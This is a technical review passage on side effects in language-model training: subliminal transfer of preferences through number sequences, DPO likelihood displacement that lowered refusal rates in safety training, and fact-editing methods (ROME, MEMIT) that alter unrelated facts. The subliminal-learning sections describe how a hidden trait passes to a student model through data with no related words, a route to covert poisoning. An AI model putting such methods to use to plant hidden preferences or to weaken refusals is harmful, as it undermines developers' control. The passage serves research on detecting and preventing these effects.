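Researchers have also used overlapping output vectors to explain how a preference can pass from one model to another through training data that contain no related words. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of numbers with a model that preferred owls. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

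Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the softmax bottleneck links the probabilities of some unrelated tokens, which they call token entanglement. When a teacher model gives a higher probability to "owl", a linked number such as "087" also becomes slightly more likely and appears more often in the sequences the teacher generates. A student model trained on these sequences learns to produce "087" more often, which also raises the probability it gives to "owl". Each number's probability rises very little, but the student trains on about 30,000 examples.

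In their most striking experiment, which involved no training, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favorite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1 to 90 percent. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several of the same animals. For most animals, the numbers tied to the animal were also unusually common in the training data that its teacher model had generated.

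Zur and colleagues found these numbers by telling the model in a system prompt to love an animal and checking which number became most likely. This shows that the animal and the number are linked in the model's behavior, but not that the link is in the output matrix, because a system prompt affects every layer. Their filtering test also points to other causes. When the teacher could use only tokens with a probability above 5 percent, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano was still about 28 percent, down from 60 percent.

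A comparison between two versions of a model suggests that the fixed vectors are not enough to explain the link. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, gave similar prompts to Llama-3.2-1B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The two versions' output vectors were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.979). After instruction training, 18 of 20 animals had at least one number that made them more likely, compared with only one animal in the base version. The base model may not treat "you love 23" as an instruction, but even then the vectors alone would not produce the effect, because something has to move the hidden state in the right direction first.

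*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* compared Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The correlation between output-vector similarity and the effect of the prompts was low in both models, at 0.188 in the smaller and 0.108 in the larger. Two Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive link between numbers and animals when the test scored all the digits in order. These experiments used only prompts, so they don't show what happens in training.

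### Rival explanations for the training effect

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the training effect more directly. They found that the preference still transferred when the student trained only on tokens not entangled with the animal, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Ignoring those positions in training eliminated the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

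This does not rule out a smaller role for entanglement. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) studied a bias toward certain answer letters in Qwen2.5-7B and found evidence for both explanations. Leaving out divergence tokens cut the transferred bias to a quarter of its size, a level within the noise, but the entanglement geometry still predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

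Blank and colleagues attribute the transfer to a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behavior when added to its hidden states. They measured the average shift that the teacher's system prompt caused in its hidden states. When they removed this shift while the teacher was generating the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The student's hidden states had shifted in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. This account and token entanglement can both be partly right, because a steering vector specifies the move *d* and the output rows determine which tokens that move favors.

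Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the training setup and the system prompt. Most experiments with open models had used low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at adapter rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and neither transferred when all the weights were trainable. A student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers, but in only about 13 percent when the test omitted the prompt, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Since the output rows are the same with and without the prompt, the difference must come from the hidden states.

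The effect also occurs without LoRA, however, so it is not simply a LoRA artifact. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it in Pythia-160M with all the weights trained by plain gradient descent. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) also reports that the usual procedure can hide the effect. Some models that had shown no transfer acquired the preference when only their embedding matrix was trainable. The number sequences had therefore contained the information, but those students had not learned it under the usual procedure.

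Tang and colleagues also provided some of the best evidence for a simple link between tokens. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's sequences with a random draw from those counts. The new sequences kept none of the teacher's ordering, but they still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Number frequencies alone can therefore transfer much of a preference in some models, but this doesn't show that the link lies in the output rows.

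Transfer between separately trained models helps distinguish this effect from the one in Madl's main experiments, where the preference for a word passed in full to a separately trained student. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, 97 percent of students that started from the teacher's own base model preferred the animal more than any control student did. The share fell to 19 percent when the student's base model had different starting weights and was trained on its data in a different order. The median gain was 0.8 percentage points for these students, compared with 35 for students that shared the teacher's base model. An accidental overlap between "owl" and "087" would not recur from one training run to the next, so the drop fits Zur and colleagues' explanation, but it fits equally well with any other explanation based on one model's particular weights.

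Madl also applied the row edit to number sequences. The teacher preferred a certain digit, and the student trained on number sequences with that digit left out of the comparison. The student's probability for the digit rose to only about 0.017, roughly 110 times the original value but far below the 0.5 reached with random tokens. Making the digit's row perpendicular to its neighbors removed the increase, while making it perpendicular to random directions did not. Madl concludes that entanglement contributes to the transfer in this setting but is not its main cause. The test involved closely related words, since 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbors were other numbers, so it did not examine whether an overlap as remote as the one between "owl" and "087" can transmit a preference.

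## Why preference training can raise the opposite answer

In Madl's experiments, training raised the probability of a word's neighbors, and the word's own probability rose with them. Preference training raises the probability of one answer while lowering that of another. If the two answers have similar vectors, the two updates mostly cancel, and the remainder can raise the probability of a third answer outside the comparison.

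### What the DPO loss rewards

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The method starts from a reinforcement learning goal: earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. For the best possible model under that goal, the reward of a response equals β ln(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a constant. Here π is the probability the model gives the response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's probability, and β sets the price of moving away. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares the preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> with the rejected response *y*<sup>−</sup>:

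$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>) rises from 0 to 1, so the loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred response from −10 to −20 and that of the rejected response from −12 to −30. The gap grows from 2 to 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to give the preferred response.

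In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. Since all probabilities add up to 1, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

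### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

The simplest case has one prompt and answers of one token each. As in the "happy" example, a step that raises one token moves the hidden state toward that token's row and away from the average row. DPO also lowers a second token, so the average cancels, and the hidden state moves along the preferred row minus the rejected row. The logit of any token *z* then changes in proportion to

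$$w_z \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

Razin and colleagues proved that the log probability of every token outside the pair changes at this rate, plus a constant shared by all of them. The tokens whose rows align best with the difference therefore gain the most relative to their old probabilities, regardless of what the tokens mean.

Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and the only other possible answer is "Yes". The difference between the first two rows is (−0.2, −0.8), and one unit in the table is a move by that vector. The rows stay fixed, and the numbers are illustrative.

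| Token | Row | Logit change per unit | Before | After one unit | After five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0.2) | −0.36 | 85% | 78% | 28% |
| Never (rejected) | (1.2, 1.0) | −1.04 | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.20 | 13% | 21% | 72% |

By DPO's objective, this training succeeds, because the log probability of "No" minus that of "Never" grows from 3.8 to 7.2. But the rows of both negative answers point to the right, and the row of "Never" reaches slightly farther, so subtracting it from the row of "No" leaves a vector that points slightly to the left, toward "Yes".

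The preferred token loses probability whenever its own logit changes by less than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. At the start of the example, that average is −0.30 and the logit of "No" changes by −0.36, so "No" becomes less likely. If the two rows had equal length, the preferred token's logit would not fall, but its probability still could. For example, if two rows of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, one unit raises the preferred logit by only 0.1, while the logit of a third token whose row has the same length and points along the difference rises by 0.45.

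Real training also changes the output rows, which helps raise the preferred token's probability. DPO adds a multiple of the hidden state to the preferred row, subtracts the same multiple from the rejected row and leaves the other rows alone. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token can't lose probability if only the rows change. The squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived for a fixed hidden state, therefore can't explain displacement by itself in this simple case. In the example, "No" would become more likely at first if the rows changed at the same rate as the hidden state. Displacement occurs only when the hidden state's movement outweighs the effect of the row changes, so similar rows don't guarantee it.

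### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models, using prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They briefly fine-tuned three models to give one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated the DPO run with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers. The table gives averages over those runs.

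| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | none notable |
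| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected answers were similar. In all six cases, variants of the preferred token also gained probability, such as "yes" for "Yes" or the same word with a space in front. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", most of the lost probability went to these variants, which is among the least harmful forms of displacement.

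The falls in the table look worse than the outcome of training because each is the largest drop between any two steps, often starting from a peak the token reached during training. Over the full 100 steps, the preferred token was among the three biggest gainers in every run for four of the six pairs. The surge of opposite answers was also brief. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points by step 5, on average over eight runs, so stopping there would have raised the opposite answer. By step 25, the lowercase "no" had gained 90 points instead. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each of the opposite tokens was among the top gainers in only one or two runs.

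In all six cases, the difference between the two rows lay mostly at right angles to the preferred token's row. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had a length of 3.14 and the part along the row of "No" had a length of 0.16. Movement in the direction of the difference therefore barely changes the score of "No" itself. These measurements fit the theory but don't test it as directly as Madl's edits to the output rows do.

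### Longer answers and the CHES score

Most responses have many tokens, each with its own hidden state. A step against the rejected response then also lowers the preferred one to the extent that their hidden states overlap, just as training on one prompt changes the answers to another. Razin and colleagues derived a formula that adds up the inner products between all these hidden states, each with a weight between −2 and 2. More than two-thirds of the weights turned out to be positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they simplified the formula by setting every weight to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

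$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

Here *S*<sup>+</sup> is the sum of the hidden states over the preferred response and *S*<sup>−</sup> the sum over the rejected one. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can change every hidden state freely, and it describes only the immediate effect of a very small step.

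The score predicted displacement well in a test on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. The researchers ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. The preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Ranking pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, or by the overlap of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

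However, part of the match may reflect response length. Nearly all hidden states in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. For their next experiment, Razin and colleagues replaced the sums in the score with averages. If the average hidden state is (1, 0) for the preferred response and (0.9, 0.1) for the rejected one, the new score is −0.1. If the rejected average is (0.2, 0.9) instead, the score is −0.8, which indicates that the pair is much safer to train on.

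### Refusal training that led to fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues next trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, which both already did most of the time. For each of about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. If only one response refused, it became the preferred response. If both refused or neither did, a reward model chose between them. They then ran DPO for one pass through these pairs.

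Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4 percent of the training requests before training and 33.4 percent after. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusals of requests outside the training set fell by similar amounts. Before training, Llama gave two nearly identical refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training on this pair of refusals and the other pairs, it wrote the email.

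More than 70 percent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Such a pair contains almost no information about whether to refuse, because both responses refuse. The hidden states of the two refusals are close, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one. If refusals as a group lose probability, only compliant answers can gain it. The CHES scores were consistent with this account, since pairs of the same type tended to score higher than pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Training only on the pairs with two refusals also reduced the refusal rate, even though every preferred response was a refusal. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers had the same effect.

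The researchers tried three remedies. The first added a supervised fine-tuning term that directly rewards the preferred response. The second kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The third replaced the data with human-labeled responses from other models, with one refusal and one compliant answer in each pair.

| Training | Refusal rate | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
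|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores | rose | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on the human-labeled pairs | did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of that term to maximize refusals. Training on so few pairs also means fewer steps, which might explain why refusals didn't fall but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

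Training on the filtered data still lowered the log probability of the preferred responses, even though the model refused more often. For Gemma, the drop was nearly as large as with the full data. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. The log probability of the preferred response is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a developer has to check which responses gained probability. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, so displacement is probably harmless in many cases. It is more dangerous where few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics.

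### Other explanations

Several researchers trace displacement to the loss rather than to geometry. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the training problem as underspecified because the loss can reach its minimum even if the probabilities of both responses shrink to almost zero. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), driving the rejected response's probability toward zero is enough to minimize the loss, whatever happens to the preferred response. Both arguments explain why the loss allows displacement, but not why some pairs cause much more of it than others under the same loss, as in the CHES experiments.

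Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a related weakness in the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They proved that the DPO loss also follows from a different optimization problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution to that problem cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 37 percent of its old value. This condition is easy to meet because a dataset typically contains only two of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt.

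An older argument holds that some decline is unavoidable. As *MaPPO* (2025) recounts it, Rafailov and colleagues showed that the average change in the preferred responses' log probability equals minus the KL divergence between the old and new models, a measure of difference that is never negative. The argument assumes that the responses are sampled from the old model, so any change to the model makes them less likely on average. A small decline would then be a normal result of training, not a sign of damage. But preferred responses are not a random sample of the old model's output, and often come from other models or from people. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, object that real training doesn't meet the assumption.

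*LeanPO* (2025) summarizes other proposed causes, including the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first, limited model capacity, and interference between training examples. The single-prompt experiments show that none of these is necessary. Without the initial fine-tuning, the probability of the preferred tokens still fell by 10 to 99 percentage points, though "Yes" rose in place of "No" only in Gemma-2B.

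Interference between examples can still make displacement worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports such interference between pairs with similar responses. Razin and colleagues derived a case in which the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and a pair for another prompt teaches the model to prefer "Sure" over "Perhaps". If the hidden states of the two prompts overlap and "Sure" is already more likely than "Perhaps" at the first prompt, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" at the first prompt.

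### Revised losses and newer models

Later work confirms that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses, including in newer models. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports this for Mistral-7B, and Cherednichenko and Klypa report it for Gemma-2. *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that process images, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls this displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO. Deng and colleagues found a related effect in their GRPO experiments, which they call lazy likelihood displacement.

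The revised losses are mostly designed to stop both probabilities from falling together. Pipano and colleagues replaced the constant β with one that grows as a response's probability shrinks. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. Cherednichenko and Klypa added a penalty for moving either response's probability up or down from its old value. Lowering both probabilities together still preserves the gap between them but now increases the penalty. Their method avoided the marked decline that DPO caused in Gemma-2.

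There is much less evidence for the collapse in refusals than for the decline in preferred responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran safety training on models from eight families, and DPO made them better at resisting harmful requests. The models also refused more harmless requests, whereas refusals fell in the SORRY-Bench experiment. Differences in the starting models and preference pairs may explain the opposite results. Cherednichenko and Klypa used models that had received only basic instruction training, and took their pairs from an existing safety dataset. Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused most unsafe requests, so most of their pairs contained two refusals. A developer who wants to make an already cautious model slightly more cautious is closer to Razin and colleagues' setup.

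It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models, because their developers publish little about their safety training. The refusal experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal.

Preventing displacement also doesn't prevent other side effects. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with a supervised term. As intended, the supervised term kept the preferred responses at almost exactly their old probability. More than 96 percent of the growing gap between preferred and rejected responses came from the rejected ones, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million in the compressed number format Yuan used for training.

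Yuan then tested the model on three tasks. Accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed (−0.55 percentage points), and accuracy at writing commands for software tools fell by 3.5 points. On a task that required one of five fixed labels as the answer, accuracy fell by an average of 30 points across eight training runs. The preference data contained no examples of this task. Most of the preferred responses were long analytical texts, and Yuan suggests that accuracy falls more on tasks whose format is less like that style. Three tasks are too few to establish this. Yuan also didn't run a comparison without the supervised term, so it's unclear whether the push against the rejected responses caused the damage.

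## How rewriting one fact alters others

Fact-editing methods calculate weight changes directly, so simple algebra gives the strength of an edit's effect on any other fact that uses the same weight matrices.

### A feed-forward layer as a store of facts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the second matrix, *W*, as a store of facts. They call the vector that enters it the key, *k*, and the vector that leaves it, *Wk*, the value. In a prompt about the Space Needle, the key identifies the building, and the value adds what the model has learned about it, including that it is in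 Seattle.

To find which parts of GPT-2 XL matter for recalling facts, researchers ran 1,000 factual prompts through the model and added noise to the input vectors for each prompt's subject. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored parts of the computation to their original state. At the subject's last token, restoring a single hidden state in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

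Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), therefore takes the key from the subject's last token. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it averages the keys that this token produces after 50 short random openings. Gradient descent then finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes *W* so that the edited key returns the new value exactly and the squared error on all other keys is as small as possible. With *k<sub>e</sub>* for the edited fact's key and *v<sub>e</sub>* for its new value, the solution is

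$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_e - W k_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

The matrix *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector. It shifts every output along the same direction, *v<sub>e</sub>* − *Wk<sub>e</sub>*, by an amount that depends on the key.

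Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their version, MEMIT, collects the keys of all the edited facts in one matrix, *K*, and the value changes they need in another, *R*. The change to *W* is then

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

MEMIT minimizes the total error instead of requiring every new value to match exactly. It also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

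### How much of an edit reaches another fact

Multiplying ROME's added matrix by another fact's key, *k<sub>j</sub>*, gives the edit's effect on that fact. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write the change in the other fact's value as

$$\Delta v_j = p\,(v_e - W k_e), \qquad p = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

The edit shifts the other fact's value by *p* times as much as it shifts the edited fact's value. The two shifts are equal if *p* is 1, the other fact doesn't change if *p* is 0, and a negative *p* reverses the direction. The facts' meaning matters only as far as the keys reflect it. When MEMIT edits a single fact, the other fact's shift within each layer is also *p* times the edited fact's, though both shifts are somewhat smaller.

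The numerator is the inner product of the two keys after whitening, which rescales them by *C* so that keys vary equally in all directions. The denominator is the squared length of the edited key after the same rescaling. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first entry. If keys typically have entries of about this size, whitening divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The whitened keys, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so editing one fact does not affect the other. Raw cosine similarity between keys can therefore greatly overstate the interference.

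Suppose the edited fact has the whitened key (1, 0) and another fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6 and the edited key has length 1, so the other fact receives 60 percent of the change. If the edit shifts the edited fact's value by (2, 0), the other fact's value shifts by (1.2, 0). Later layers determine whether this shift changes the model's answer or only makes the right answer less likely.

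Further edits cause additional shifts. The table shows how the same unedited fact changes over four edits, and how far later edits move the first edit's value from the one the developer set.

| Edit | Whitened key | Edit's own value change | *p* for the unedited fact | Unedited fact's total shift | Drift of edit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0) | none |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.8 | (2.0, 0.8) | none |
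| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | (−1, 2) | 0 | (2.0, 0.8) | (−0.8, 1.6) |
| 4 | (0.28, −0.96) | (1, 1) | −0.6 | (1.4, 0.2) | (−0.52, 1.88) |

Edit 3 does not change the unedited fact, but 80 percent of its change carries over to edit 1. Early edits tend to degrade more than late ones because every later edit can alter them. Edit 4 happens to reverse part of the earlier damage to the unedited fact.

Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly and without limit. That is the worst case, in which the shifts all point the same way. If their directions are random, the total grows only with the square root of the number of edits. If *p* has magnitude 0.01 for every edit, 10,000 edits of equal size would move an unedited fact by about one full edit in the random case and by 100 in the worst case. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) similarly concludes that two updates that point the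 same way reinforce each other and disturb more of the model's other knowledge. It proposes choosing value changes that overlap less.

### How much real keys overlap

To measure the overlap, Hu and colleagues calculated *p* for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. In all the layers they examined, most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger. A typical edit should therefore barely affect most other facts but strongly affect a few, and an average over many facts can hide these large effects.

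In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the overlap values generally clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has a sharp peak and rare extreme values. Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of total overlap because it can also rise when the extremes get more extreme. But the lists of most-overlapping pairs in the first layer also support the conclusion that larger models have less overlap. The 20th-highest value was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small and 0.07 in GPT-J. Size isn't the only factor, since the Llama 2 models had more overlap than some smaller models from the other two families.

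Some of the highest values of *p* are for odd pairs of subjects. In the first layer, *p* for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was 0.98 in GPT-2 Small and 1.00 in GPT-J. For "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", it was 0.94 and 1.00. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit in this layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French. They attribute such overlaps to a close relation between the facts.

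A simpler explanation for GPT-J is that its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, before attention has added any context, so two names that end in the same token have identical keys. The next pairs on GPT-J's list, "Windows 2000" with "Honda S2000" and "Final Fantasy X" with "Honda CBX", also fit this explanation. MEMIT edits GPT-J in later layers, where the keys also reflect the rest of the name, so these perfect overlaps probably exaggerate the risk to unrelated subjects.

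Hu and colleagues conclude that overlapping keys are the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their algebra shows that a ROME edit can't change the edited matrix's output for a key whose *p* is zero. They also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. But they didn't report whether facts with higher overlap failed sooner, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

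### Why facts about the same subject are most exposed

A model processes text from left to right, so the key at the subject's last token can't depend on the words that follow. "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Marco Reus is married to" therefore produce the same key. For any two such facts, *p* is 1, and an edit to one changes the value for the other by the full amount.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that when ROME changed the citizenship of Reus, a German footballer, to British, the edited model also gave Britain-related answers about his wife and other relationships. They found that models process the relation (such as "is a citizen of") mainly at its last token and finish in the middle-to-late layers. ROME edits the model at an earlier token and in earlier layers, before the model has determined which fact the prompt is about.

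They therefore moved the edit to the relation's last token. By itself, this made the edit spread to other subjects with the same relation, so they added a constraint to keep those subjects' hidden states apart. The combined method beat earlier ones by more than 30 percent on a new test of unedited facts about the same subject.

Other editing methods share ROME's problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, sampled 1,000 edits for Llama 3 8B and paired each with one unedited fact about the same subject and one about a different subject. The four methods they tested, including ROME and the newer, related AlphaEdit, preserved the same-subject facts less well than the different-subject facts. These methods protect other knowledge with statistics from general text, which provide little information about the other facts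 stored under a particular key.

Several edits to one subject also conflict, because a matrix can't return different values for the same key. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) gave MEMIT 100 false facts at once, either about 100 different subjects or all about "John Smith", with the same relations and answers in both sets. The last column shows their remedy, which calculates one shared value for all the facts about a subject.

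| Model | Success, 100 subjects | Success, one subject | Success, one subject with a shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |

Success dropped sharply with as few as two facts about the same subject. Dong and colleagues also varied how far apart the keys were in the smallest Qwen model, and edits with closer keys failed more often. This result and the gain from a shared value are good evidence that similar keys cause the conflict. A shared value doesn't remove the problem, perhaps because a single vector can't hold 100 new facts.

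In the "John Smith" batches, standard MEMIT also scored 98 to 100 percent on specificity, higher than with 100 different subjects. Other facts stayed the same because most of the edits had failed, so a specificity score means little without the success rate.

When edits are made one after another, later ones damage earlier ones. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared sequences of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different subjects. The tests used ROME, MEMIT and a related method on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. The first edit held up much less well when the last one had the same subject. In an earlier trial with MEMIT on GPT-J, making more edits per subject lowered the success rate but left the standard specificity score unchanged. That score covers only other subjects, so it can't detect this kind of damage.

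### Specificity tests that missed the damage

The standard score comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues published with ROME. On an earlier test, which checked randomly chosen unrelated facts, every editing method scored within about one point of the unedited model. CounterFact instead checks facts about subjects similar to the edited one. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, it checks what the model gives as the native language of other French speakers, such as Montesquieu. The neighborhood score is the share of these prompts for which the old, correct answer is still more likely than the new one.

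By this measure, ROME looked precise, scoring 78.9 percent on GPT-J, compared with 83.0 for the unedited model and 10.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Making more edits did more damage. In Meng and colleagues' later tests with 10,000 edits, MEMIT scored 73.7 percent and ROME, which makes its edits one at a time, scored 50.2. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT's score also fell steadily when it edited one fact at a time, although it lost far fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) calls such degradation a recurring finding and notes that methods which confine edits to unused directions still affect other outputs.

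CounterFact overstated specificity even for single edits. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) tested single edits on GPT-J using CounterFact+, a version that puts the edited statement before each test prompt. For example, the model had to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

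| Version of GPT-J | Neighborhood score, CounterFact | Neighborhood score, CounterFact+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 20 |
| Fine-tuned with a limit on weight changes | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |

The unedited model's score also drops, probably because the added sentence itself makes "English" more likely. The edits account for the rest of the drop in the edited models, which is 22 points for MEMIT, 26 for ROME and only 5 for the fine-tuned model.

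In another example, the researchers used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The logits of related words such as "Vatican" also rose. Comparing only "Paris" and "Rome" would miss this, so the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' probabilities for all tokens. Putting the edited statement before the prompt raised this divergence to about 11 times its value for MEMIT on GPT-J and 5 times for ROME.

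These failures can be explained without overlap between different subjects' keys, because the prompt contains the edited subject. Its key triggers the full value change, which attention can carry to later words. The rise of "Vatican" is consistent with overlap between the output rows of related words. A specificity test therefore needs to include both prompts that mention the edited subject and prompts about similar subjects.

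### What an edit does to a learned structure

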